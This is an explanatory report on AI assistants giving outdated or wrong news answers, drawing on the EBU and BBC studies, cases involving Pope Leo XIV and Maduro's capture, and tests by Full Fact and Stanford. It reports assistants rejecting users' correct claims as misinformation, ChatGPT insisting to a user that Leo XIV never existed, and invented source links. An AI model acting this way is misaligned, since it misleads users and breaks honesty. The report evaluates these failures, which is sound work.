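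The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), continues with "45% of the time". That overstates the finding, because the 45 percent also includes correct answers without a source. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often answers are false, and the study didn't count outdated answers separately.

The broadcasters' prompts may also have raised the number. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to RTVE" without a matching link, and the EBU suspects that the request caused this. The raters also worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were using, and one of these, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI.

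The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy. But the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants, including those two, in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

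### Three answers that named Francis

Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. The report includes three answers that named Francis as the current pope more than five weeks after his death and about three weeks after the election of Leo XIV.

ChatGPT gave the first answer on 28 May, in Swedish, to the Finnish broadcaster Yle. It linked to a page on Yle's website and to the Wikipedia article about Yle. The links suggest that it ran a search, but other broadcasters in the study caught ChatGPT inventing links. The evidence doesn't show whether it relied on an old page or answered from memory and attached links that didn't support the answer.

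Gemini answered in Dutch the next day, without links, and advised the user to search the website of the Dutch broadcaster NOS for "Pope Francis". The answer looks like it came from memory, but the missing links are weak evidence of this because so many of Gemini's answers lacked them.

Copilot's answer of 30 May, also in Dutch, is the most informative. It named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death, citing the Dutch Wikipedia article about him for both. Because the answer included his death, a missing search or an old page can't explain the mistake. This report calls it an old-value error. The model didn't reject the update, since it repeated that Francis had died, but it failed to infer that he was no longer pope. Similarly, some models in the experiments by Wallat and colleagues recognized that a fact could change but didn't act on that.

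The report doesn't state how many of the roughly 92 answers to this question named the wrong pope, but the share was at most 38 percent. The report lists the six questions whose answers most often had significant problems other than sourcing, and the six whose answers least often did. The pope question is on neither list, so its rate of such problems must lie between 18 and 38 percent. That rate would include answers that named the wrong pope, but it also includes other faults, so the true share could be much lower.

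The EBU gives two explanations for outdated answers. Sometimes the source was old, as when Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. In other cases, the assistant misrepresented a current source. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility in May 2025, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. The report doesn't discuss whether assistants sometimes failed to search at all, though later incidents suggest this is a common cause.

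### Denying that Leo XIV exists

On 31 October 2025, ChatGPT told a reporter that there had never been a pope named Leo XIV. National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* describes this and two similar conversations that the reporter's colleagues had with ChatGPT. Claude and DeepSeek also denied that Leo XIV existed when asked that day, while Gemini and Perplexity answered correctly.

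The reporter then told ChatGPT to look the pope up online, and it gave the right answer, which is good evidence that it hadn't searched the first time. ChatGPT's explanation was that it had relied on knowledge ending in June 2024. That is plausible, but a model has no reliable record of why it gave an earlier answer.

A June 2024 cutoff would also fit some of the answers in the broadcasters' study. ChatGPT had referred to Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes that Scholz had left office only a month earlier. Stoltenberg, however, had left in October 2024. Both men held their posts in June 2024, as did Francis. ChatGPT could also have taken the names from a page published around that time, so the pattern is weak evidence for the cutoff at best.

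A model released after an event may still need to search for it, because its training data can end much earlier. According to CJR, a version of ChatGPT that people were using in January 2026 had a cutoff of September 2024. The Register reassures paying users that GPT-5 must know about Leo XIV because OpenAI released it after his election, but the release date doesn't show that. The EBU also lists a basic version of GPT-5 as the default for free users by mid-October 2025, so the failures may have come from that model.

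The other two conversations differ from the reporter's. In one, ChatGPT correctly gave the date as October 2025 but said there had been no papal death, resignation or conclave since Francis's election in 2013. The date and the cutoff it gave implied that it was missing more than a year of news, but it still treated its lack of information about a conclave as evidence that there hadn't been one.

In the other, ChatGPT gave the correct date of Leo's election but claimed that Francis had resigned and was living in a Vatican monastery. Those details match Benedict XVI, who resigned in 2013 and moved to the same monastery. ChatGPT must have had current information, most likely from a search, and combined it with an older story. The user had asked about a rumor that ChatGPT was denying Francis's death, which may have led it to answer as if he were still alive.

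The problem persisted into February 2026. In The Irish Times' *My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me*, the writer asked ChatGPT to replace a man in a family photograph with the pope. ChatGPT inserted someone she didn't recognize. When she objected, it told her that no Leo XIV had ever existed. She replied that Francis had died in 2025, and it answered that it couldn't present false facts as real.

Her account doesn't indicate that ChatGPT searched. A request to edit a photograph doesn't look like a question about the news, so routing might well have skipped the search. But her later messages disputed a fact that a search could have checked in seconds, and the answers still didn't change. She doesn't mention asking for a search, and ChatGPT may have made one and rejected the results.

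Her messages put the update into the conversation, so the later replies were old-value errors as well as outdated answers. In the experiments on documents, by contrast, most models accepted most of what they read, true or false. One possible reason for the difference is that developers train assistants to correct users' false claims, and a true claim about events after the cutoff can look just like a false one. Gemini 3's doubts about the year 2025 may have had a similar cause, but none of these reports tests the idea.

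Making assistants more trusting of users could cause the opposite error, accepting false claims. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou of Stanford tested chatbots on news questions that contained one subtly false detail. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary multiple-choice questions. With the false detail, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19 percent and Grok 4's to 70 percent. Checking the claim would help whether the user is right or wrong, whereas a general tendency to believe or doubt users helps in only one of those cases.

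### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results at length. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise, replying that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

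Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources, while Claude did not confirm it at first, according to a summary of the article in Briefly's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the critic Gary Marcus, whom Wired had asked for comment, lists only ChatGPT and Perplexity as failures.

Wired called the wrong answers expected behavior, since a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argues that a company that advertises live search is selling a defective product if the product doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events.

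The second test shows that the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. A missing search is the best explanation for ChatGPT's answer on 3 January, but the test doesn't prove that ChatGPT failed to search. The raid was only hours old, and a search might have returned mostly older pages about tensions between the two countries. Gemini's 15 sources make this less likely, because they show that current pages were available, but the two products use different search systems.

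A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. The answer could therefore have come from stale data. The cause was again a routing decision, but the statement doesn't make clear whether Perplexity skipped the search or ran one that used less computing and found old pages. Perplexity's reference to late 2025 is consistent with either.

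Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked several assistants whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the news. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but called the reports speculative and rejected the premise. This points to a different cause from the other incidents, because it is the clearest case in which an assistant retrieved current pages and rejected what they reported. The article is dated 5 January, the same day the Tow Center got a correct answer from ChatGPT, so the wording of the question or chance may have decided the outcome.

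Some caution would have been reasonable on the first morning, since the event was extraordinary and early reports of a raid can be wrong. A careful assistant could have said that it had found no confirmation, but ChatGPT and Perplexity told users they had probably been misled. Assistants had also become less likely to decline a question. They declined 0.5 percent of questions in the broadcasters' study, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's earlier test.

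### Wrong one day and right the next

Each of these incidents comes from one or a few attempts. If an assistant gives an outdated answer on one day in ten, a single check will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and a single screenshot of a failure will make the problem look much more common than it is. Measuring the rate requires asking the same question repeatedly.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. They then rated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The criteria included consistency from day to day and timeliness, which covers whether a model recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date.

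Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, so outdated answers had not disappeared by the autumn of 2026. These errors matter most when someone is asking about their rights or benefits. Full Fact also found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases. The cause of a change from one day to the next is unclear, because an assistant may search on only one of the days, or search on both and find different pages.

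*AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, from the trade website Search Engine World, tested AI search products in 2026 on 44 facts known to have changed. It judged 242 of 1,500 answers, or 16 percent, to be outdated or wrong. It found no invented changes for facts that had stayed the same. In one run, Google's AI Mode gave Germany's standard sales tax correctly but stated that the reduced rate for restaurant meals had expired at the end of 2023. The reduced rate had been back in force since 1 January 2026. The 16 percent combines outdated answers with other mistakes. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, because the site chose facts that had changed.

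A clear mistake about a person can have more than one explanation. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026) reports that Claude attributed two quotes from Adelita Grijalva to her father, Raúl Grijalva, the congressman she succeeded, who had died months earlier. Claude may have relied on outdated knowledge of who held the seat, or it may have confused two people with the same surname.

The Stanford test offers the best evidence on how often search is at fault. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's BBC news. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 percent correctly. Suzgun and Zou had AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent, the chatbot hadn't found relevant content, and in 32.7 percent it had answered from a different source on the same subject. When a chatbot had the right source, it almost always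 answered correctly.

This suggests that disbelief, as in the Republic World test, is much less common than a failed search. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the researchers had chatbots answer in their own words. The questions also asked for details such as figures and places in new articles, so the model often had no older answer in memory to conflict with the new one. A question about a new pope or a captured president is harder in one respect, because the model already has an answer and may not search.

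The broadcasters' figures are about 18 months old, and the products have changed since then. The 45 percent describes free products in the late spring of 2025 and is not a current error rate. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study by Owen Queen and James Zou that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had weakened substantially or no longer held within 15 months of publication. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat its study on a rolling basis.
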